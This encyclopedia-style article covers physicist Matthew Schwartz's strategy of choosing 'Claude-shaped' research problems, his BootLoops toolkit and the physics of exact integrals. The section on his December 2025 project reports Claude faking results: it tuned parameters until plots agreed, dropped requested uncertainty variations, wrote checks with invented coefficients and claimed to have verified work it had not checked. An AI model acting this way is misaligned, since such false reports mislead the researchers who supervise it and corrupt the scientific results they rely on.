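# Matthew Schwartz's strategy of choosing "Claude-shaped" research problems

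## The essay, its author and the basic ideas

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard University, coined the term "Claude-shaped" for research problems that suit what current AI language models do well. The name refers to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) reports that he got more from Claude once he "stopped fighting" it. He had been correcting the way the model worked, but now he changed the problems instead and let Claude look for ones that suited it.

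Schwartz describes what had been going wrong as an impedance mismatch. In physics, this term refers to two systems that each run well alone but fit together badly, so that most of the energy entering at one end never reaches the other. According to DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, the mismatch is between what scientists want and what the models are good at. Schwartz responded by concentrating on exact calculations, and he built an open-source toolkit, BootLoops, to carry them out.

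### Schwartz, the dates and the money

In *Vibe physics*, an earlier essay for Anthropic, Schwartz (2026) gives his field as quantum field theory, the branch of physics that deals with what matter is and how particles interact. He has written a textbook on it and is a principal investigator at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, which the US National Science Foundation funds. His first paper using modern machine learning, from 2016, was an early application of deep learning to particle physics. Since 2022 he has tried to push AI towards symbolic work, which means manipulating formulas rather than numbers. Two of the methods that BootLoops combines come from papers he co-wrote in 2024 and 2025. One narrows down the formula for an integral by working out where the integral can stop varying smoothly, and the other fits a formula to very precise numerical values.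 So he started with calculations he could judge himself, which he could not do in the fields he went into later.

He is also enthusiastic about AI. According to Physics World, in a careers session at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver, he was much more optimistic about it than the two speakers before him.

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz took Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory using only text prompts. The resulting paper came out on 5 January 2026. Anthropic published his account of the work, "Vibe physics", on 23 March, as one of two pieces accompanying the introduction to its new science blog. In April he sat on a Harvard panel about AI agents. Judging by the university's own report, Pattison's *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, the January paper was still the main example.

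The work behind the new essay began after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, in the summer of 2026. Schwartz wanted to know whether the model's skill at cybersecurity would carry over to scientific computing. He first had it gather calculation methods scattered across four programming languages into one framework, and write code for methods that existed only in papers. He then worked with 19 collaborators for about three months. The essay, the BootLoops 1.0 toolkit and a paper describing it all appeared on 1 October 2026. The software is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter it.

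These dates complicate the essay's main claim. Between December and the summer, Schwartz changed both his problems and his model, moving from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. Nobody compared the two models on the same problems under matched conditions. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the gains from choosing better problems from the gains from using a better model.

Schwartz (2026) acknowledges in *BootLoops* that Anthropic funded the project, but says that it is not an official Anthropic project and that the company does not endorse the results or the views. He gives Harvard as his only affiliation. Claude Fable 5.1 helped write the paper, and AI wrote the toolkit, apart from modified copies of public programs, which are still credited to their original authors. Schwartz takes full responsibility for both the paper and the toolkit.

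The disclosure is clear, but Anthropic, which sells Claude, still funded the work and published the essay that praises it. Schwartz also wrote both main accounts, and DeepTech's report mostly retells what he wrote. His statements about how much time he saved, or how well a collaboration went, are therefore testimony from an interested party. His mathematical results are easier to verify, because the code is public and another physicist can rerun it without trusting Schwartz, Anthropic or Claude. The toolkit also runs with Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, so its users are not tied to Anthropic.

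### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program. To turn the model into an agent, a developer wraps it in software that does these things for it. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or a person intervenes.

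Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, works this way. In the December project, Schwartz ran it in an ordinary code editor and gave Claude a folder of files to read and write. Claude could compile an old Fortran program that simulates particle collisions, write a script to analyse the output, check the results and try again. Schwartz calls the move from chatting with a model on a web page to working like this "the real phase transition".

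A model's harness is the software and instructions around it. Claude Code is a harness for Claude, and Codex is OpenAI's harness for its GPT models. Schwartz calls BootLoops a harness too, though it differs somewhat from these, since it can run inside Codex or inside Claude Science, Anthropic's harness for scientists. BootLoops is mainly a large collection of mathematical programs that share file formats, so the output of one can go straight into the next. It also includes plain instruction files for the model to read first, which cover what each program does, when to use it, what its output means and how to test the answer. If no existing program will do the job, the model extends one or writes a new one, tries it on cases with known answers and adds it to the collection.

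Any improvement from one problem to the next is in the toolkit and its documentation, which a later model can continue to develop. The model itself learns nothing from this, because its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change.

With BootLoops, the language model plans the calculation and runs the programs, which compute every number and symbol. Schwartz says the model never has to supply a digit itself, and that no result depends on the model to judge what is correct. In the kind of scientific AI familiar a few years ago, such as AlphaFold, the result comes directly from a neural network, which in AlphaFold's case predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.

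Claude does not supply the digits itself, but it wrote most of the programs that do, and a faulty program can produce the same wrong digits every time. Schwartz warns elsewhere in the paper that a search program with a bug may skip part of the search space and still report that it covered everything. The design does give researchers a fixed program to inspect. Its output is the same each time, and a second program that shares no code with it can test that output.

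Schwartz also distinguishes BootLoops from systems that aim at autonomous science, such as The AI Scientist, which takes a machine-learning project from the first idea to the written paper. He built BootLoops for a model supervised by a person who sets the targets and standards.

### Feynman integrals and closed forms

BootLoops grew out of Schwartz's own work predicting what happens when particles collide. Quantum theory gives only the probability of each possible outcome. Physicists compute a number for each outcome, called the amplitude, and the square of its size gives the probability. To find the amplitude, they draw the ways the incoming particles could turn into the outgoing ones, up to some level of complexity. Each drawing, called a Feynman diagram, stands for a mathematical expression, and the amplitude is the sum of these expressions.

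In the simplest diagrams, the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles fix the momentum along every line. If a diagram contains a closed loop, any amount of momentum can circulate around it without changing what goes in or comes out, and physicists must add up the contributions from every possible amount. This sum over a continuous range is a Feynman integral.

In the basic case, each internal line of the diagram contributes a factor 1/(q² − m²), where q is the momentum flowing along the line and m is the mass of its particle. For a diagram with two loops and seven internal lines, one multiplies seven such factors and integrates the product over two momenta, each with one component for energy and three for the directions of space. The result depends on the masses and on the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles.

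A computer can often evaluate such an integral for one chosen set of masses and energies. The answer is then a number, and a different energy means another run. A closed form is a formula for all of them together, built from named functions and constants. A much easier integral shows the difference. Take the area under the curve xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ between x = 0 and x = 1, where a and b are whole numbers. One could measure that area afresh for every pair of values. Or one could use the closed form

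a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

where a! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. The formula gives every case at once and also shows how the area shrinks as a and b grow, which a list of measured areas would only hint at.

The named functions used for Feynman integrals are more exotic than factorials, and logarithms are the simplest of them. Even an extremely precise numerical value does not show which functions belong in the formula, so finding a closed form is a separate achievement from computing a hundred correct digits. What counts as "named" is partly a matter of convention. Some of the constants that turn up have no classical name, and BootLoops allows them as long as the formula includes an integral that defines them.

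### Exact, sampled and rounded numbers

With a = 8 and b = 2, the formula above gives an area of exactly 1/495, or 0.0020202... Schwartz uses this integral in the BootLoops paper as a toy example, small enough to show what goes wrong with the two usual ways of calculating a number by computer.

The first is Monte Carlo estimation, which here means choosing ten thousand random values of x between 0 and 1, computing x⁸(1 − x)² for each, and averaging the results. The average will be close to 1/495 but will differ from run to run. About two runs in three will land between 0.00200 and 0.00204, an error of around one percent. With plain sampling, each further correct digit requires a hundred times as many samples, so thirty digits would take something like 10⁶⁰. The usual error bar doesn't guarantee the accuracy, because it is itself estimated from the same random sample.

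Floating-point arithmetic, the ordinary arithmetic of computers, has a different weakness. It keeps a fixed number of digits, usually about sixteen, and rounds off the rest after each step. Suppose a program multiplies out x⁸(1 − x)² and integrates term by term, which gives 1/9 − 1/5 + 1/11. In fractions, that is 55/495 − 99/495 + 45/495, or exactly 1/495. Rounded to four decimal places, it is 0.1111 − 0.2000 + 0.0909 = 0.0020. The leading digits cancel, leaving only two meaningful ones.

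With sixteen digits the error here is trivial, but the same method fails for x⁸⁰(1 − x)²⁰. The sum now has 21 terms, the largest around 2,000, and they cancel almost perfectly to leave about 1.8 × 10⁻²³. Rounding errors in the large terms are around 10⁻¹³, billions of times bigger than the answer. The program still prints the usual number of digits, with no warning that they are all meaningless.

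Anyone who knows the closed form would avoid this error, but most integrals that scientists care about have no formula so simple. In those cases, a program can work in whole-number fractions throughout, as in the sum above. It can also attach an error bound to every number and enlarge the bound at each step. When calculated to four decimal places, the small sum then comes out as 0.0020 ± 0.0001, which is imprecise but correct. In the large sum, the bound would be far larger than the answer, so the user would see at once that no digit was reliable and that the calculation needed more precision.

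Schwartz uses "exact" for values with no error, values with a proven error bound, and closed forms that a user can evaluate and test to any number of digits. The word is a little strong for the closed forms because, as Schwartz says himself, the evidence for most of his is numerical agreement to a great many digits, not symbolic proof.

The distinction matters more when a language model has written the program. If a bug shifts an answer by half a percent, the shift falls within the uncertainty of a Monte Carlo run with a one percent error, so the wrong answer will look correct. The same bug shows up by the third digit when the answer is checked against a value known to thirty digits.

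## Why supervising Claude like a graduate student was costly

In December 2025 Schwartz supervised Claude the way he supervises a graduate student, by setting a problem, reading what came back and asking for corrections. He had no thirty-digit value to check Claude's answers against. This method produced a publishable paper in two weeks, but he later gave it up. His observations are of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, and don't necessarily describe newer models, although he still had to catch mistakes in his 2026 work.

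### A second-year student's problem

Several groups had by then announced "AI scientists" meant to carry out research from start to finish. Schwartz found their successes "a bit forced", because the developers ran hundreds or thousands of trials and declared the best one interesting. He thought models might have to go through graduate school before they could do research from start to finish.

In Schwartz's department, first-year theory students mostly take courses. In the second year they get a well-defined project, often a follow-up to an earlier study, with established methods and a clear endpoint. Older students choose their own direction and sometimes find that the original question was wrong. Schwartz judged that the models could already do the coursework, so he gave Claude a second-year project. He reasoned that if Claude failed at a project where he could check every step, it would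 certainly fail at an open-ended one.

The project was to "resum the Sudakov shoulder in the C-parameter". When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they can produce a quark and an antiquark, which may radiate gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Each quark, antiquark or gluon turns into a spray of particles called a jet. The C-parameter describes the shape of the whole event with a number from 0, when everything flies out along one line, to 1, when the particles spread evenly in all directions.

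With only three particles, C can't reach 1. Their momenta must cancel, so they lie in a plane, and the most even arrangement, three equal momenta at 120 degrees to each other, gives C = 3/4. Any higher value needs a fourth particle. Physicists calculate how often each value of C occurs as a series in powers of the strength of the strong force. The first term covers events with three particles, so it has a finite, nonzero value just below 3/4 and drops to zero above it. The second term adds events with four particles, which can have C above 3/4, but it also contains the square of ln(C − 3/4), which grows without limit as C falls towards 3/4.

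This edge is the Sudakov shoulder. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the coefficients of the logarithms. With a typical value of 0.118 for the strength of the force, the logarithmic terms at C = 0.751 add up to more than twice the height of the original step. A correction larger than the thing it corrects means that the series has broken down, and calculating a third term would not fix it. The standard remedy is resummation, which adds up the largest logarithms from every term of the infinite series at once to give a smooth curve.

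Schwartz had good reason to think the problem was safe. The physicists Catani and Webber had already identified this shoulder and worked out its leading logarithms, so some of the right answers were known. Schwartz and two colleagues had resummed similar shoulders for two other event-shape measures. The old Fortran simulation program, EVENT2, was available for comparison. He was confident he could do the calculation himself, and the field still lacked a careful and complete treatment.

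### Text prompts only

Schwartz first asked the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed "pitifully". So he coached Claude by typing instructions into Claude Code, without letting himself edit files or paste in his own calculations. He could pass on calculations from GPT or Gemini if those models had also worked only from text prompts. He wanted to know whether any set of prompts, like the instructions a supervisor gives a talented student, would lead a model to a good physics paper.

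Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan. Schwartz had the models merge the best ideas, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages, from the geometry of the collision to the documentation. It wrote up each task in a separate file and read its earlier summaries before going on. Schwartz found that models work much better when they can look material up than when they have to hold it in one long conversation. Each stage took between 15 and 35 minutes. He still had to monitor Claude's progress. It announced that it was ready for stage 2 after doing 7 of the 14 tasks in stage 1.

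By the end of the third day, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The final version came after 110 drafts. In an appendix, Schwartz counts 270 sessions, 51,248 messages and about 36 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. He estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising. That is about one message for every four seconds of his time, so he can have read only a fraction of them.

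### The errors and how he found them

By 22 December the draft looked professional and the plots matched expectations. Then Schwartz actually read it.

When Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". He kept checking and found more of the same. Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots agreed, instead of looking for the mistake that made them differ.

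The worst example was the plot of the final prediction with its uncertainty band. Theorists draw such a band by varying energy scales that they have some freedom to choose and seeing how far the result moves. Schwartz had asked for the standard variations, which are associated with the initial collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation. Claude decided that the collision variations were too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked right, and by then Claude was no longer finding errors when Schwartz asked it to double-check. He writes that it "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". The hoping is his interpretation; he could observe that the plot looked as if it followed his instructions but didn't.

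Claude made a more serious error at the beginning of the paper, where it copied part of the factorization formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Calculations of this kind start from such a formula, and the rest of the work follows from it. The formula splits a probability into factors that physicists can work out separately. Here there is one factor for the initial collision, one for each of the three jets and one for the soft (low-energy) radiation. Each depends on a different energy scale, and physicists use this separation to sum the logarithms.

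The copied formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not immediately notice that its jet factors were wrong. A jet factor has to describe how much each jet shifts the quantity being measured. Near this shoulder, a jet shifts C only through momentum that points out of the plane of the event, so a jet factor built for another measurement describes the wrong effect. Schwartz needed hours to be sure of this. He then told Claude, in a single prompt, that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it should derive a new function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what depended on it.

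Claude also got the soft factor wrong in the draft, asserting without a derivation that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. Schwartz thought the set-up looked off and had Claude start from scratch. This time Claude found that the effect depends on the square of the out-of-plane momentum. The abstract of the finished paper uses this quadratic behaviour to explain why the distribution has a step, so the early draft had contradicted one of the paper's main findings.

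Claude's checks were no more reliable than its derivations. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with the ordinary series when expanded term by term, it kept producing "verification" documents with invented coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. At another point, while turning a formula into code, it simplified the formula in a way that allowed the factor that should have done the resummation to be set to 1. The program then reproduced the unresummed result automatically, so the agreement meant nothing, and it took hours of debugging to get Claude to admit this. Claude also wrote "verified" about things it hadn't checked, and tended to stop looking after finding one error.

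Schwartz tried several workarounds. He told Claude to "check again" until it found nothing new. In Claude's configuration file, he banned phrases such as "this becomes" and told Claude to show the calculation or say that it didn't know. Such instructions helped a little, but not enough.

He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, written out in far more detail than the paper needed. This was more useful, because the models caught each other's errors and GPT solved an integral for the soft factor that Claude couldn't. But all three could still agree on a wrong answer. Schwartz went through the work himself and found terms they had all missed. None seemed able to correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard convention for removing infinities from a calculation, and they left in a stray log(4π). The models learned from much the same literature and probably share some of their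 mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent calculations would be.

At least one error seems to have remained after all of this. The version of the paper dated 7 January defines C as 3/2 times a sum over pairs of particles, counting each pair once. For three equal momenta at 120 degrees, that formula gives 3/8. The correct value, derived a page later in the paper, is 3/4, so the 3/2 should be 3. The error looks harmless because the separate formula for three particles is right, but it makes the definition of the paper's main quantity wrong by a factor of two.

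### What the two weeks produced, and what they cost

Claude worked very quickly once Schwartz had told it what was wrong. He had to walk it through cross-checks that are standard in the field, such as testing that the result does not depend on an arbitrary choice of energy scale, and each one exposed bugs. He estimates that a student who didn't know how to do such a check might need two weeks, while Claude took about five minutes, even when his instructions were brief and rude. Claude also wrote working code in several languages, handled routine algebra and calculus, pulled together results from many papers and redrew figures as often as he liked.

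The finished paper contains a new factorization theorem, with previously unpublished jet and soft functions, and a smooth prediction across the shoulder. Schwartz, judging his own paper, calls it a valuable contribution to quantum field theory. He says that physicists are using it and that a follow-up project is comparing it with experimental data. The paper's introduction is more restrained about its practical use: data are sparse near this shoulder, whereas the corresponding shoulder for another measure, heavy jet mass, affects how precisely physicists can determine the strength of the strong force. The abstract attributes all the calculations to Claude, but according to the essay, GPT solved the hardest integral.

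Still, Claude produced the paper in two weeks under supervision, though it couldn't write it from one prompt. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him and a second-year student one to two years, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. Two weeks is six to eleven times faster than the solo estimate, which roughly fits his claim of a tenfold gain.

These figures measure calendar time, though, and the supervisor's own hours may have fallen much less. A supervisor who meets a student for an hour a week spends about fifty hours a year on that student. Schwartz spent at least that long on Claude in a fortnight. He doesn't say how many hours he would have spent on a student, so the comparison is rough, but on these numbers Claude mainly replaced the student's labour.

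Schwartz spent hours checking because he had no easy way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. He says the faked plot and the correct plot look similar, so he couldn't tell by looking which was right. He could compare the theory with the EVENT2 simulation, but Claude could do the same and tune its parameters until the two agreed. Catani and Webber's earlier results covered only some of the coefficients. The other cross-checks worked only because Schwartz knew they existed and asked for them. He had to go through every step himself. He admits he would have had to do that with a new student too, but a student would never have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

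Other researchers also noticed how much the work depended on Schwartz. Duraisamy (2026), an academic at Michigan, describes him catching errors, pushing back when the model took shortcuts and steering it through a landscape that "only he could navigate". Another physicist wrote in a blog post, *AI and practice of theoretical physics* (2026), that the tools work best in areas people have already explored, and that a colleague who tried them on little-explored problems in higher dimensions found them much less effective. Schwartz had deliberately picked a well-studied problem close to his own earlier work. A more original problem would have offered fewer known results to compare with, and supervising Claude in this way would probably have taken him more work.

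### The impedance mismatch

In his March essay, Schwartz treated Claude's weaknesses as those of a junior researcher. He put models at the level of a first-year student around August 2025 and a second-year student by December, and extrapolated to the level of a new PhD or postdoc by about March 2027. He said they lacked "taste", the sense of which research directions might lead somewhere. On this view, a supervisor tolerates the model's errors, as with any student, and waits for it to improve.

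By October he had a different explanation, the impedance mismatch. In physics, impedance measures how hard one has to push to get a given amount of flow or motion. When a wave passes straight from a medium with impedance Z₁ into one with impedance Z₂, the fraction of its power that gets through is

4Z₁Z₂ / (Z₁ + Z₂)²

If two media have equal acoustic impedances, all the sound power passes from one to the other. The impedances of air and water differ by a factor of about 3,500, so only about 0.1% of the power of a sound in air enters the water, and the surface reflects the rest. An engineer can reduce the loss by putting another material between the two media or by choosing media that match better.

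DeepTech paraphrases Schwartz as saying that Claude and GPT are good at science but are not scientists. A physicist wants a colleague who keeps to the agreed conventions, remembers what the project is for and admits to being unsure. Opus 4.5 was poor at all of that. It was fast, wrote fluent code and had read widely, but Schwartz spent much of his effort making up for what it lacked. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the new essay, describes him correcting every sentence, pulling Claude back from dead ends and steering it away from irrelevant threads. Claude was equivalent to a strong graduate student working at twenty times the speed, but Schwartz found the collaboration exhausting.

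On this view, some of the December failures came from the job Schwartz had given Claude. When a student hands in a complete draft, it usually means months of thought, and a clean plot usually means that someone has struggled with the data. Claude could produce both in days whether or not the physics was right, so habits that work well with students misled him. He would have to train an immature model or wait for it to improve, but he could respond to a poor fit straight away by changing the problem. He decided to treat Claude "like the collaborator it actually is", in the words that Zinner quotes.

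The metaphor explains the choppy prose, forgotten conventions and loss of direction better than it explains the uncertainty band or the checks that Claude reported but never made. The first three matter less when a problem doesn't require Claude to write well, remember conventions or stay on course. The others are false reports however the work is divided. A better-suited problem doesn't prevent false reports, but it can make them much easier to catch if ordinary programs compute the numbers and someone can test the answer independently, as Schwartz arranged in BootLoops. He therefore needed problems that suited Claude's strengths and had answers he could check without relying on Claude's word.

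## How to recognise a problem that suits Claude

The published summary of Schwartz's October essay defines Claude-shaped problems as the ones "best suited to the capabilities of the current generation of LLM tools" (large language models). Because the definition depends on the current generation of tools, a problem that didn't suit Opus 4.5 in December may suit its successors. But it gives a researcher little help in choosing a problem, because it doesn't say what those capabilities are.

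According to Zinner's account of the essay, Schwartz credits Claude with broad knowledge, fluent coding, a command of current mathematics and statistics, and the ability to read papers quickly, appendices included. He found it no help with deep conceptual questions. DeepTech defines a Claude-shaped problem more narrowly, as one on which researchers in a discipline are stuck, unaware that it was solved long ago in mathematics, physics or computer science. That definition doesn't cover all of Schwartz's work. For example, he worked with two economists on a system that reruns the code behind published economics papers and compares the output with the printed tables. DeepTech counts this as Claude-shaped in a broader sense, though it mainly requires a lot of careful programming.

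Schwartz's list of strengths comes from his own projects. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses a much larger record, 207,000 research sessions, to study how scientists use Claude, why they use it more for some tasks than others, and how usage relates to capability. Usage is an imperfect guide to which problems suit a model. Specialists who don't know that a method for their problem exists may never bring the problem to Claude, even if Claude could handle it well.

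### How Claude came to do the searching

Schwartz knew that the integrals from his own field also appear in cosmology and string theory. Claude then told him that a large class of them, whose integrands are products of polynomials raised to powers, has the same form as the integrals statisticians use to compare models of count data. Population geneticists, ecologists and single-cell biologists encounter such integrals. As the toolkit grew, Schwartz prompted Claude to look for more problems outside physics that it could tackle.

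DeepTech reports about 400 candidate problems and 36 manuscripts, all 36 of which Schwartz is still checking. If each manuscript covers one candidate, more than 90% of the candidates did not lead to a manuscript. Claude could evidently propose problems faster than Schwartz and his 19 collaborators could pursue them, so someone had to choose which ones to pursue.

### Five questions to ask of a candidate

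The BootLoops paper and the accounts of the essay suggest five questions for making that choice. These questions are a reconstruction from Schwartz's remarks, not his own checklist.

One sign that a problem suits Claude is that a method for solving it already exists, perhaps in a distant field. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, awards star ratings by sorting quality scores into groups. The boundaries are meant to make the scores within each group as similar as possible, measured by their squared distances from the group's average. The usual programs start from a guess and improve it, but they can get stuck on a grouping that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. With 400 scores and five groups, there are about a billion ways to place the boundaries, but a method from 1958 always finds the best one in a few hundred thousand steps. It works out the best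 way to divide the first few scores, then uses that result to divide slightly more, until it has covered the full list. Schwartz applies this method to Medicare's ratings.

Requiring a known method rules out problems that need a new concept. The former theoretical physicist von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, reasoned similarly when he challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old subfield. He wanted a calculation that seemed out of reach in practice but that researchers knew how to do in principle, because nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it. About a month later, Claude had computed a nine-loop amplitude in N=4 super-Yang–Mills, a highly symmetric theory that physicists use as a testing ground. AI had also solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that September, so it may be able to solve a problem that has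 no known method, but the outcome is much harder to predict.

One sign that a problem suits Claude is that programs can do the work, so that no number depends on the model's judgment. For example, US law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion. Regulators judge each monitoring site by a three-year figure and drop the decimals, so a site at 70.9 passes, whereas it would fail if they rounded to 71. A program can repeat this calculation from the public readings without any opinion from Claude, but it can't determine whether 70 is the right limit. This criterion rules out problems whose answer is a judgment, and it is hard to meet in much of theoretical physics, where, as Schwartz wrote in March, a lot depends on intuition and on choosing the right approximations. A bad plan by the model can still waste days of computing, but it shouldn't get a wrong number accepted as long as the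 final check is independent of the plan.

A problem that suits Claude can be cut into bounded steps. In December, Claude crashed in the middle of a task and lost its context, and Schwartz told it not to do too much at once. He concluded that it could handle only small steps. This limit has since loosened. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes giving agents a high-level objective and letting them work for days. His method relies on "test oracles", which are trusted ways to check a program's output. A step can therefore be long if it ends in something testable. Projects are still a poor fit if the researcher expects to change the question halfway through, because nobody can write the test in advance.

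One sign that a problem suits Claude is that its answer is much easier to check than to find. Take the formula a! b! / (a + b + 1)! for the area under xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ. Without knowing where it came from, a reader can put in a = 8 and b = 2, get 1/495, and compare that with the area worked out directly. One match isn't enough. Suppose Claude had instead proposed one divided by the number of ways to choose 2b objects from a + b + 2. That formula also gives 1/495 for a = 8 and b = 2, and it gives the correct 1/6 for a = b = 1, but for a = 2 and b = 1 it gives 1/10 when the true area is 1/12. Each test takes so little effort that the reader can run enough of them to catch the error. A reader can't do this with a prediction that takes ten years of fieldwork to test, or with a long derivation that an expert has to read line by line.

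The last test is whether breadth of knowledge helps more than depth in one field. Schwartz had Claude reproduce a result from one of his own papers. Claude took about twenty minutes, whereas his original code had taken him weeks to write. It also pointed out that one of his steps was inefficient and that there was a better algorithm, which he hadn't known about. Breadth helps less when the specialists already know every relevant method and are still stuck.

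A known method, bounded steps and a need for breadth make Claude more likely to succeed. A researcher who misjudges one of these usually ends up with a failed attempt. The researcher can tell whether Claude succeeded if programs compute the numbers and the result is easy to check. Without these safeguards, a failed attempt can look like a success, as it did in December.

### Three problems compared

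The table applies the questions to the December 2025 C-parameter calculation, a two-loop Feynman integral, and an open question in ecology about which theory of forest diversity to pursue.

| Question | C-parameter calculation | Two-loop integral | Theory of forest diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a method exist? | Yes, in the same field | Yes, spread across physics, mathematics and computing | For testing a given theory, but not for choosing one |
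| Can programs do the work? | Only part of it | Yes | No |
| Can someone cut it into steps? | Yes, 102 tasks | Yes | Only after someone fixes the question |
| Is the answer cheap to check? | Only in part | Yes | No |
| Does breadth beat depth? | No | Yes | No |

The C-parameter project looked like a safe choice, but its factorization formula depended on a correct physical picture of the event, and no program could supply that picture or easily test it. Other parts of the project suited the models better. The soft factor required a hard integral, but once the integral is set up correctly, a program can check a proposed answer numerically. So the five questions are worth asking about each part of a project as well as the whole.

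The two-loop integral called the "central-mass double box" has seven internal lines, one of them massive. Finding its closed form takes geometry to learn where the integral can become singular, computer algebra to reduce many related integrals to a few, and methods from experimental mathematics to recognise the constants. Few physicists know all of this well. According to DeepTech, one of the hardest integrals of this general kind can be enough for a PhD thesis, while anyone can check the answer by running two scripts and comparing digits. Schwartz describes closed forms for such integrals as "hard to produce and easy to check". For the central-mass double box, the formula and an independent numerical value agree to at least 109 digits.

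The ecological question fails nearly every test. One candidate answer is Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory, which ignores all differences between tree species and treats birth, death and migration as random. A program can calculate how well the theory fits a census of real trees, and Claude did this for a forest in Panama. But a poor fit doesn't show which of the ignored differences ecologists should study next, and two rival theories might fit the same census equally well. The choice depends on what ecologists want to explain. A researcher can still give Claude a suitable calculation from an unsuitable question, as long as nobody mistakes the result for an answer to the whole question.

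### Easy to check, and easy to train on

Before Schwartz, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in a 2025 essay on the asymmetry of verification that AI will first master the tasks that are easy to verify. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. Other work, including the December draft, takes longer to check than to produce.

Wei argues that developers can train a model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the successes, but only if they can score each attempt quickly and reliably. In BootLoops, the check is there to protect the person who wants to use the result, not to train the model. It runs only once or a few times per result, so it can take hours, which would be far too slow for scoring millions of training attempts.

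DeepMind's FunSearch, which Schwartz cites as a predecessor, found new constructions in combinatorics by using a program to score a language model's proposals and continuing the search from the better ones. This requires a score that improves as the proposals get closer to a solution. The thirty-digit test in BootLoops can't guide a search this way, because a formula with one wrong coefficient may fail as badly as one that is wrong throughout. Other programs therefore have to narrow down the possibilities before the test is applied.

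If Wei is right, the range of Claude-shaped problems should grow fastest where developers can build automatic checks. His argument gives no reason to favour problems that combine distant fields, which is where Schwartz suggests looking. A problem can also be easy to check without being worth solving for science, as a sudoku is.

### The convex hull

Schwartz justifies the search across fields with an image from geometry. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every point x in the hull is a weighted average of the original points p₁ to pₙ,

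x = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + ... + λₙpₙ

where none of the weights λ is negative and they add up to 1. In the BootLoops paper, the points are what scientists already know, and Schwartz wants to use AI to "fill in the convex hull of humanity's scientific corpus". He contrasts this with pushing the boundary of knowledge outwards in a single direction.

Schwartz says the hull contains every combination of a method from one field with a question from another. The 18 fields in his project alone allow 306 ways to pair one field's methods with a different field's questions, and every field has many of both. For many of these pairings, hardly anyone knows both fields. A language model has been trained on the literature of both, and it can write the code to apply one field's method to the other's question.

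The image is misleading in one respect. Applying a method to a question can produce something nobody knew, whereas an average of known points can't lie beyond all of them. For example, the anisotropic Watson integral describes how often a random walker on a cubic grid returns to its starting point when it moves at different rates along the three axes. Whether the integral has a closed form for general rates had been an open question since 1939. Schwartz, working with the mathematician Noam Elkies and the physicist Thomas Grimm, proved that no formula of the kind people had been looking for exists. To get this new result, they used a BootLoops program originally written for Feynman integrals. Schwartz says that no single ingredient of his methods is new.

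A new combination can therefore produce new knowledge, meaning a result that nobody had before, but such results differ in how much they matter. The Watson theorem answered a question mathematicians had already asked, whereas the exact calculation for the Panama forest mostly quantified something ecologists already believed.

Schwartz also says that much of the hull is "unvisited". This may be because nobody knew both fields, in which case a model with broad knowledge has a real advantage, or because people who knew enough of both saw nothing worth doing there. His successful examples show that the first happens, but not how often. The 400 candidates might help to answer this if Schwartz published the rejected ones with his reasons for dropping them.

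Evidence from science as a whole weighs against his hopes. Karpf describes a study by Evans and co-authors, who found that research using AI tends to concentrate on a smaller set of topical questions, with less exchange between different lines of work. These associations don't prove that AI caused the narrowing, and Zinner notes that the study's 41 million papers mostly predate generative AI, so it can't refute a claim about what agents with broad knowledge could do. But Schwartz saw a similar tendency in his own project, where Claude favoured old, highly cited debates when it searched for problems. A model that knows every field may still choose the most famous questions in each unless someone directs it elsewhere.

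## Why exact integrals became the first target

Schwartz had Claude work in his own field before it looked for problems in others. Together they found closed-form formulas for thirty Feynman integrals, most of them by a method called the bootstrap. Finding such a formula is hard, but Schwartz points out that a physicist can usually evaluate the same integral numerically, to any precision, without knowing the formula. The physicist can then check a proposed formula by comparing its value with the numerical result.

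Wilhelm (2026) makes the same observation in a talk, *Speeding up Analytic Calculations in Theoretical Particle Physics via ML*. He contrasts the noisy data that machine learning usually deals with and the exact problems of theoretical physics, whose solutions are "hard to calculate but easy to check". He sees this as a reason to apply machine learning to them.

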